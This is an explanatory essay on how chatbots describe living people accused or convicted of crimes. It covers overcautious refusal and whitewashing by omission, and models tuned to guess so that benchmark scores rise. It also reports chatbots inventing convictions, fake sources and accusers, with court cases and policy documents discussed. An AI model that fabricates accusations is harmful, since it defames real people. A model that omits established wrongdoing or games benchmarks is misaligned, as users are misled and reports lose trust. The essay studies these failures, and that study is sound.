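# How language models should describe living people accused or convicted of wrongdoing

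## What can go wrong when a model describes a living person

Language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI-written search summaries. People use them to look up other people, including some who have faced accusations, criminal charges, lawsuits or convictions. A model's description of such a person can attribute to them something they did not do, or leave out something they did.

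Users usually ask about a person in ordinary terms, such as "Tell me about X". Suppose X is a building contractor whom prosecutors charged in 2014 with defrauding customers and falsifying safety records. A jury acquitted X of the fraud but convicted X of falsifying the records. One model answers that X is a contractor who went to prison for defrauding elderly homeowners. Another says only that X is a contractor with thirty years' experience restoring old houses.

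The first answer defames X. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. Courts require more than this, particularly fault, before they hold anyone liable. X's conviction is no defence, because the jury rejected the fraud charge and the model made up the prison term and the elderly victims.

The second answer whitewashes X. Whitewashing means leaving out or playing down a person's established and relevant wrongdoing. Every sentence in the answer may be true, so a fact-checker who checked them one by one could miss the problem. But a homeowner about to hire X would want to know about the safety records.

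### Accusation, charge, civil finding, conviction

Much of the damage comes from mixing up legal terms. An accusation is a statement that a person did wrong. Anyone can make one, including the plaintiff in a lawsuit, and it may be untested. A charge is a formal accusation that the state brings in a criminal court. Prosecutors need some evidence to bring a charge, but much less than they need to win a conviction, and they drop some charges and lose others.

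A civil finding comes out of a lawsuit, often between private parties. The judge or jury decides that a person is responsible for a wrong, typically because the evidence makes it more likely than not, and the court usually orders that person to pay money. A conviction is a criminal court's determination of guilt, after a guilty plea or a trial in which the prosecution met a much higher standard (in English-speaking countries, proof beyond reasonable doubt). A civil court's finding that someone is liable for fraud therefore does not give them a criminal record.

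A model that says someone was convicted when they were only charged has defamed them. Describing a convicted person as merely "accused" is also an error, because it makes their wrongdoing look unproven.

### How a model comes to write a false accusation

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The model has no file on a person to look up. It composes a description word by word, and the result resembles what people tend to write about someone like that person. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that in ordinary writing an accusation usually follows a question such as "What was Person A accused of?", so the model is likely to produce one whether or not anyone has accused Person A.

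ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the false claim apparently arose from that association. This kind of error is usually called a hallucination, meaning false content that a model presents as fact. Invented crimes often come with invented quotations and newspaper articles, because real crime reports contain quotations and cite newspapers, so the false reports read just like true ones.

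In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why models guess. They prove that a model's error rate when producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Some facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. These facts are nearly impossible to sort unless the training text contained them. The share of them that a freshly trained model gets wrong should be at least the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if that text had no errors.

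A verdict is arbitrary in much the same way. Nothing about X's name or trade predicts what the jury decided on each count.

The bound applies to a model that has completed only this first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often teach it to guess instead, because guessing can raise its score but not lower it on most of the tests on which developers compete. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

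The main technical remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to answer from, as AI search does, instead of relying on what it learned in training. It helps a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company's models wrote biographies of notable people and another model checked each factual claim. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show that the stronger GPT-5 model got about 3.7% of claims wrong without web access and about 1.0% with it. Even at the lower rate, about one in four biographies containing thirty claims would include an error, assuming errors are independent. Most of these errors are presumably wrong dates and job titles, though the figures do not separate them from errors about crimes.

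Retrieval can also introduce errors of its own. The fetched page may be wrong or about somebody else, or the model may misread it. Even an exact quotation can mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search on how to help a person having a seizure, where the search engine copied a list of things *not* to do word for word from a web page and displayed it as advice. The same mistake with a court report could present an acquittal as a conviction.

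James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia as the source. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article did not say this. Keene has not proved these allegations, and Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its article. If the allegations are true, retrieval made the error worse in one respect, because the citation gave readers more reason to believe it.

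### Private people, public figures and people known for one crime

A model answering from training alone does worst on people who have rarely been written about. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the subjects of its questions into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 5% of the answers were correct and 94% were invented, with no basis in anything the model had learned about the subject. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were invented in this way, and the remaining 14% were false but built on real associations.

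Most private people belong in the first group, and a leading question makes a model more likely to invent something about them. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, none of them people, and asked models about them. Six widely used open models treated the invented things as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, which takes their existence for granted. "What did X do to those homeowners?" similarly assumes that X did something to them.

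Recent models can do better than this on people. Before releasing *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an openly available model family, its developers tried to get it to go along with a nonexistent lawsuit against a real private person. They also asked it for biographies of private people, which it mostly declined to write or gave with disclaimers. It almost always rejected the false lawsuit, but did so less reliably in a language with little training text, so a private person's protection from false accusations may depend on the language of the question.

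Much has been written about public figures, such as politicians, executives and celebrities, so a model is less likely to invent their lives entirely, and its errors tend to be more believable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models that confuse two scientists and found a lower error rate when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. This held in every model setting; in one Claude setting, the rate was 17.4% against 34.2%. The errors came from associations between a person and a field, an institution or a role, rather than from a preference for the more famous name. The test did not cover crime, but the finding is worrying there too, because a model could make the same kind of error about prosecutors, crime reporters and victims, who all appear in print alongside crimes they did not commit. Whitewashing also does the most harm when it concerns public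 figures, because the public has a legitimate interest in their conduct.

Nearly everything in print about a person known only for one crime concerns the offence, so a model will probably connect the name with the crime but may still get the verdict or the person's part in it wrong. Leaving out the crime would leave almost nothing to describe. Yet many of these people never sought a public life, and the conviction may be decades old. Saying little is a sensible default for private people, and reciting everything is closer to the right default for a head of government, but neither works for someone known only for a crime.

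### Why reducing one failure can increase the other

The simplest way to stop a model from making false accusations is to have it mention less wrongdoing. Suppose a model could make 100 statements about people's crimes, of which 90 are true and 10 are false, and it cannot tell which are which. If its developer suppresses half of them at random, this removes, on average, five false accusations along with 45 true statements. In the extreme case, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

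Henderson and colleagues warned that a developer worried about defamation suits could tune a model to produce only positive content, which is much easier than making it accurate. In 2023, software could already tell positive from negative text with over 97% accuracy on one popular test, but nobody had a comparable tool for telling true from false. A model tuned this way would conceal real harm done by public figures.

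A model can be silent about a person by refusing to answer or by leaving a relevant fact out of its answer. After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere, but an omission gives no sign that anything is missing. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured both. They prompted 14 models with "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% did not match the person in question.

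A model was counted as omitting a crime if it left out one that at least 80% of the models attributed to the same figure. In English, GPT-4o omitted at least one such crime for 9% of the 310 figures in one group of developed countries. The measure is rough, because agreement among models doesn't prove that a crime took place and shorter answers naturally omit more. The models also date from 2024. But refusals and omissions rarely occurred together, so a developer who counts only refusals will miss much of the whitewashing.

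Jung and Gonen found that models which held back more often on invented concepts also tended to hold back more on real ones, as one would expect if caution were a single general tendency. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who asks models about himself, has seen both sides of the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving information. GPT-5.1 gave him two incorrect facts. A Qwen model's answer was correct that there was no widely recognised figure of his name, but it included no biography, which Monperrus counts as a different kind of failure.

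A model can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones. On a test of short factual questions without web access, OpenAI's small GPT-5 reasoning model answered 26% of questions wrongly, compared with 75% for its predecessor, while the share of right answers fell only from 24% to 22%. How much a model knows is also partly separate from how readily it guesses. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon is the least prone to guess, giving a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it fails to get right. So a developer that reduces false accusations by making its model vaguer about everyone has probably chosen an easy method when others were available. Neither test measures whether a model leaves out a conviction.

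### Who stands to lose

The person described has the most at stake but is often unlikely to learn of an error, because chatbot answers appear in private and can differ each time. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a 2026 study of AI incidents, describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He complained to Norway's data protection authority with help from noyb, a digital rights group. The study reports no decision or fine, but it does report that ChatGPT later began searching current news articles for information.

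A user deciding whom to hire, rent to, vote for or date can be harmed by either failure. Victims' interests are easy to forget because users rarely ask the chatbot about them. When a model omits a conviction, it also omits what a court established about the harm done to the victims, and the public misses a warning it may need.

For developers the risk is partly legal. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit over false statements that Robby Starbuck attributes to its AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that a defendant can also be liable for *continuing* to publish a defamatory statement with the required state of mind, so ignoring complaints is risky. Whitewashing carries no comparable legal risk, because the people it harms can seldom sue. A developer that follows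 only its legal incentives will therefore tend to build models that say too little.

A good answer about X has to avoid both failures. The model must first make sure it has the right X and check that the accusation exists. It must then state exactly what someone alleged, a court found or X admitted, decide whether a conviction from 2014 still belongs in the answer, and give it proper weight relative to the rest of X's life. If the description is still false, the developer has to correct or remove it. Only testing for both failures will show whether these steps work. The standards for each step come from court decisions and the written rules of model makers, encyclopedias and newsrooms.

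## What courts have decided about false accusations by chatbots

Few courts have ruled on false accusations by AI systems. The four main rulings come from Georgia, Delaware, Munich and Hamburg, and none awarded damages. The judges disagree on some basic points, including whether a warning that the software makes mistakes protects the company that runs it.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The elements of a defamation claim vary somewhat from place to place. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five for Delaware: the statement is defamatory, a third party received it, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understood its defamatory character, and it caused injury. American plaintiffs generally must also show that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. Judges developed these rules for human speakers, and some suit software better than others.

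Falsity is the easiest element of defamation to judge, because a sentence about X, the contractor whom a jury acquitted of fraud but convicted of falsifying records, is true or false no matter what produced it. American courts overlook small errors if the gist is right. X would have no claim over a wrong conviction date, but probably would have one over a statement that the jury convicted X of fraud.

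Publication is harder to prove. In defamation law, it means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject, so a chatbot does not publish a falsehood by telling it to the person it is about. People often discover these errors by asking a chatbot about themselves. To sue, they have to show that somebody else received the same falsehood, and the records that could prove it belong to the company that runs the chatbot.

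The statement must also refer to the plaintiff. A full name is usually enough to identify the plaintiff, but not when several people share it. This is the difficulty in Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft over an answer that allegedly combined information about him with information about another man.

The fault requirement is the part of defamation law that fits chatbots worst. In the US, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable publisher would be. A public figure has to prove actual malice, a legal term that refers to knowing a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, rather than to spite. A language model has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the question becomes what the company's employees knew. According to Adams, a plaintiff who sues an organisation must ultimately prove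 that the people in it who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. But no engineer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The most promising way around this is to give the company notice that its chatbot is making a particular false statement. If the chatbot keeps making it, the company can't easily plead ignorance.

Many American states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, a doctrine called defamation *per se*. Others require evidence of lost business, a damaged reputation or distress.

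### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated American radio programme about gun rights. In May 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The lawsuit was real, but the foundation had filed it against the attorney general of Washington State, alleging harassment.

Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), describes how the false claim arose. Frederick Riehl, a journalist with ties to the foundation, already had the complaint and a press release about it. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary of an embezzlement case in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer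 and chief financial officer. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl established that this was untrue, and ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning she decided the case on the evidence without a trial. OpenAI won on three grounds, any of which would have been enough.

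The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read the output that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit was filed. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices also warned of errors, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the output.

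The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors of this kind. He mainly argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because OpenAI knew that it invented things. Judge Cason replied that this would replace negligence with strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, because he had chosen to join that debate and could answer falsehoods before a large audience. He therefore had to prove actual malice, which he could not do because he had not shown even negligence.

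Third, Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking actual damages. That concession also defeated his argument that harm should be presumed because the output accused him of a crime. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction first, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

The case was a very weak test because the only reader checked the claim himself and told nobody, and the plaintiff agreed that he was unharmed. Law professor Eric Goldman concludes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, his critique of the suit, that the ruling reveals little about when the makers of these models might be liable. He also points to a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. As the largest company in the field, it more or less sets that practice, so it will probably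 always meet the standard, while a smaller developer may not.

The ruling comes from a county trial court and binds no other court. Its reasoning about Riehl also applies narrowly. Unlike Riehl, a homeowner who asks a chatbot about X has no copy of the court file, no contact at the organisation concerned, and probably no warning that the chatbot can't open the relevant document.

### Starbuck v. Google

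Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker best known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Claims Journal reports that he later dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, and on July 24, 2026 Judge Adams refused.

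The suit concerns 22 statements made by Google's AI tools between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Starbuck alleges that all are fabrications, and Google does not contend that any is true. Thirteen were about sexual misconduct, abuse or stalking, or about women who had supposedly accused him of these things. Four placed him at the Capitol riot. Another four attributed a conviction, a guilty plea or a "confirmed criminal record" to him, and the remaining one was that he had lied about serving in the military.

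According to Starbuck's *Complaint*, a Google chatbot called Gemma supported these statements with invented evidence. It allegedly cited articles that did not exist, attributed some of them to real journalists, and named accusers who did not exist. When someone pressed it about the abuse allegations, Gemma allegedly retracted them in full and then made new false accusations about the workplace.

Starbuck had complained to Google well before the 22 statements. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, then wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the statements came two days after the second letter.

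#### Who received the statements

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the chatbot's statements about him. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had seen them, and that two unnamed people had approached him in 2025 about statements from Google's AI. The complaint also cites the chatbot's own output, which put the number of users it had given false information about him at 2,843,917.

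That figure is very probably another invention. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of what the company's other users have seen, and a plausible answer to the question would include a precise number. Google similarly objected that Starbuck wanted the court to accept the AI's output on this one matter while rejecting it on nearly everything else. Adams would not throw the figure out, because in Delaware a complaint survives if recovery is reasonably conceivable. The test is whether the alleged facts are possible, and the judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. It was possible that Google's AI had tracked its users and given an accurate count. Federal courts require more at this stage, so the same complaint might have been harder to sustain there.

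Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that, to prove publication at trial, someone would have to name the two strangers and question them under oath, and that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

#### What Google knew

For this motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. His best evidence is the two letters. Neither side put them before the court, but Adams held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people at Google who could have acted but did not. Both letters predate all 22 statements, so they can only have warned Google about earlier versions or the general problem, and how specific they were will matter a great deal.

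Starbuck relies on another supposed admission by the chatbot, that Google deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. The judge called the theory "sensational" but let it stand until the parties have exchanged evidence. This admission deserves even less trust than the user count, because a model's account of its makers' motives is also generated text, and users can elicit it with leading questions, as Google says happened here.

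The judge also treated the invented sources as possible support for actual malice, following older cases about fabricated stories. That reasoning works for human writers, because someone who makes up a newspaper article knows that it is made up. But an article invented by Gemma is not evidence of what any Google employee knew, unless the employee had already learned that Gemma was inventing articles about Starbuck and did nothing about it.

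#### Why Walters did not help Google

Google relied heavily on the Georgia ruling. Adams distinguished it mainly because Judge Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and Starbuck's case had no such record yet. The claims also differed, since Walters had argued that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes in general, while Starbuck alleges that he told Google about falsehoods about him and that Google did nothing. Delaware also does not require a plaintiff to show that the recipient believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would have counted for less there.

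For the same reason, the judge could not yet consider Google's disclaimers. They were not in the complaint, and the judge could not tell how they were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck ever saw them.

Google argued that damages should be governed by the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and courts do not presume harm. The judge found it unnecessary to choose between the two states' laws because Starbuck's complaint alleged enough harm under either. Tennessee recognizes emotional distress as an injury even without financial loss, and Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. He says the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, made this fear worse, and that police have arrested a person for threatening to kill Starbuck.

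The ruling only allows the case to proceed, and no court has found that Google defamed Starbuck. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether the claim is viable. Walters's suit also got this far. According to a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the court refused to dismiss his case in January 2024. He lost it sixteen months later.

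Courts may eventually address harm more fully in a third American case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview showed users a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the claim, the kind of loss Walters lacked. By late 2025 no court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

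### The German injunctions

German law makes it easier to stop a false statement than to win damages for it. A plaintiff who only wants a court to forbid the statement does not have to prove fault, and can get a temporary order (an interim injunction) with evidence that makes the claim credible. Two courts have granted such orders against AI companies.

The Hamburg case came first. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted a list on X of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. Grok included Campact, a campaigning association, and falsely stated that a high share of its money came from the federal government. In its order of September 23, 2025, LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, treated the statement as untrue because Campact denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered nothing to show otherwise. The burden was on xAI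 because the statement was damaging in its context. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the court claimed jurisdiction because the post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association, not merely because people in Germany could read it.

xAI did not escape by pointing out that a machine had written the post. The judges reasoned that Grok's account advertised its answers as based on facts, so readers would give them particular weight, and that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on an account that it ran. Publication, so troublesome for Starbuck, was no difficulty here, because anyone could read the post.

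#### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In the second case, someone searched Google in January 2026 for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It then falsely linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to unrelated companies, described them as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about it. Its leading source, a law firm's article about a different business, mentioned neither publisher.

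The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that day, saying it could not handle the complaint through that email address, and sent them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still returned much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had previously held search engines liable only after someone told them of an obvious violation, because a search engine can't check the whole internet and nobody could use the internet without one. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the overview because it was Google's own statement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but this theory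 of liability far from ordinary.

They had several reasons. Google's system had evaluated other people's pages and written an answer with its own wording, structure and advice, instead of listing the pages. More importantly, some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence how it worked. Google could also check the overview against the pages underneath it without contacting anyone. People can search well without an AI summary, so liability for the summary would not threaten search itself.

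The judges also worried that if Google were not responsible for a claim its system had made up, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claim.

Google replied that users could check the overview by following its links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, for which a publisher is liable even though the full article inside may correct it. They said the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

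Google won on two claims. The judges did not think the first, that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The second did not appear in the overviews and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. But Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customers' complaints on review sites were not enough. So in Germany, an operator may be liable even if its model faithfully summarises unverified complaints.

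The judges considered whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. The offending text had since disappeared, but this did not help Google because it had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its system would produce the text again.

The plaintiffs were companies, but the court derived their protection from the personality right that German law gives to individuals. Its reasons for calling the overview Google's own statement do not depend on whom the overview describes. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, once a court sees the output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself.

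Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google planned to appeal the ruling. A few days later, a Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. German procedure allows no further appeal over an interim injunction to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's top civil court, so that court could settle the question only in a full lawsuit.

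### Disclaimers, leading questions and design

AI companies' main defence is that everybody knows these systems make mistakes. In the Walters case, OpenAI pointed to a line below the box where Riehl typed his questions: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." It argued that the output is probabilistic by nature, and that almost everyone agrees a responsible user checks it before relying on it. AEI, an American think tank, also stresses how many warnings Riehl received.

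Goldman observes that hardly anyone could sue over a chatbot's statements if a general warning were enough to protect the company. A newspaper could not protect itself by printing on every page that some of its stories may be false. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who set out the case for liability in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), similarly argues that readers still take a specific accusation seriously when a general disclaimer accompanies it. Companies also promote these products as a good way to find things out. The Hamburg judges held such promotion against xAI, and the Munich judges thought that Google could not promote its product this way and also rely on a general warning.

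The companies have a better argument when their warnings are specific. A user who reads "I cannot open that link" can see why that particular answer is worthless, and Riehl's case would have looked quite different without that warning. A developer that wants legal protection from its warnings should therefore probably attach them to the doubtful claims instead of putting them at the bottom of the screen, which would also be better for users.

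The companies' other defence is that users provoked the false statements. Google contends that manipulative questions produced the chatbot's supposed admissions about Starbuck. Some questions in the complaint were loaded. Gemma made its false statement about "at least 8 women" when asked how many victims Starbuck had. Someone who elicits a falsehood about himself in order to sue over it deserves little sympathy. But ordinary users also ask loaded questions, often because they have heard a rumour, and in the Munich case the loaded word came from Google.

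The companies have a serious point about fault. Judge Cason warned that under Walters's theory, anyone who ran a language model would be liable for its mistakes, no matter how much care they took. Such strict liability would also strengthen the existing legal incentive to whitewash wrongdoing.

Volokh would tie liability to what a company could reasonably have done. If someone notifies the company of a specific falsehood and it fails to block it, a court could find actual malice. A private person, who needs to prove only negligence, could point to a missing safeguard, such as a check that quotations are real. Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), goes further and would treat a defamatory chatbot as a defective product. A court would then decide whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, and would not need to consider the state of mind of the chatbot or its engineers.

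This seems the most sensible approach for private people, who may never learn of an error in time to give notice. It also avoids the weakness in Walters's case, which was that he attacked the release of ChatGPT as a whole and never named a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Plaintiffs can now name one more easily, because developers have shown that they can cut wrong answers sharply while losing few right ones, and the Munich judges described a specific check, comparing a summary with its sources. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the check would have caught the particular falsehood. And a design standard set by the largest companies could be open to Goldman's objection that they would be judging their own work.

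### Whether Section 230 applies

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law passed in 1996, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Because of this defence, a person defamed by a stranger on a social network can usually sue the stranger but not the network.

Section 230 protects only against liability for other people's content. It defines the provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. When ChatGPT produced a fictitious embezzlement case against Walters, no third party had written the accusation, so the content seems to have been OpenAI's. Volokh concludes that Section 230 does not protect such output, and the definition seems to support him.

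Neither American ruling tested a Section 230 defense. It was not among Judge Cason's three grounds, nor among Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit, which concerned damages, publication and actual malice. The companies can still try it in other cases, though their choice of other arguments suggests that they do not think it is their strongest.

Immunity would be a better defence for AI search. Suppose an AI Overview copies, word for word, a newspaper's sentence that misstates the verdict in a defendant's trial. The false statement is the newspaper's, and Google is in a similar position to an ordinary search engine. If the overview paraphrases the article, the answer is less clear. If it adds a prison sentence that the article never mentioned, Google has helped to create the falsehood and the defence should fail. Henderson and colleagues argued that immunity therefore depends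 on the technical details of how a system produces its text.

The Munich judges made much the same distinction under European law. The EU's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that host other people's content, but the judges found that Google could not use this protection because it had done more than host. A company that wants these protections has a reason to quote its sources exactly and add nothing to them.

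## The written rules: model makers, encyclopedias and newsrooms

Defamation law applies only after somebody has received a false statement, and it does little about whitewashing. Other rules apply earlier, while someone is deciding what to write. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and journalists and Wikipedia editors have older rules on describing people accused of crimes. The companies' rules are quite specific about phone numbers and home addresses but vague about accusations.

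### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI organised the current version, dated October 29, 2026, around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. An answer can harm X, the contractor, who takes no part in the conversation. Both values should help X, but they are very general.

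The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had no separate section on defamation, but it gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model might make. Its privacy section was a "root" rule, which neither users nor outside developers could override. Models had to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was somewhere online. They could give information about public figures that was "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".

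Read literally, that last condition would stop a model from mentioning a senator's bribery conviction, which is public but harms the senator. OpenAI can't have meant this, since its examples concerned phone numbers, home addresses and credit cards, not criminal records. But the gap matters because OpenAI also told its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflicted, which, for a question about someone's crimes, means refusing to answer or leaving the crimes out.

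OpenAI, by contrast, warned in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. That version also told models not to steer users through selective emphasis or omission, which is probably the closest OpenAI has come to a rule against whitewashing.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules puts more emphasis than the old version did on not exposing private information or breaking applicable laws. Those laws could include defamation law, though it is unclear which country's would apply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases, which include most questions about accused people. KIberblick's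 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic relies more on a model's character and judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells its Claude models not to deceive people, including through technically true statements or selective framing that deliberately create a false impression. An answer that left out X's conviction and presented X only as an experienced restorer of old houses could break this rule. But the rule concerns deliberate deception, and a model that omits a conviction out of excessive caution may not be trying to deceive.

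The constitution does discourage excessive caution. A passage quoted by the technology site The Decoder tells Claude to give people real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The passage is about advising users on their own problems, so it is unclear how far it applies to information about other people. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, argues that the constitution, which is addressed to Claude, underplays its impact on individuals. X has particular reason to worry about this, as someone who is neither a Claude user nor an Anthropic customer.

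AI companies also publish usage policies, which bind the people who use their models. Meta's policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, bans using the model to create defamatory statements. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 listed defamation beside threats and harassment. Its replacement, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026 and says the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". Google's policy of December 2024 bans harassment, deceptive impersonation and violations of privacy, and xAI's policy of January 2025 also covers privacy. These policies help little when the model itself makes up the accusation, as ChatGPT did with Mark Walters.

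In its published guidance as of 2025, Google wanted its Gemini app to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but it did not list reputation. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions required Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims. This rule is reasonable on balance, but it doesn't cover what Grok should do with an accusation whose outcome it cannot find. Publishing instructions at least lets outsiders look for hidden ones that shield particular people.

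### Wikipedia's policy on living people

In May 2005 an anonymous editor posted a hoax on Wikipedia, writing that people had briefly suspected the journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and that nothing was ever proven. The hoax stayed online for about four months. Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a policy on biographies of living persons that December and have been revising it since.

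The policy requires a high-quality published source for any contentious claim about a living person. Gossip does not count, nor do blogs self-published by anyone other than that person. Editors must immediately remove a contentious claim that is unsourced or poorly sourced, without discussing it first, whether it flatters or damages the person. Anyone who wants to restore the claim must justify it.

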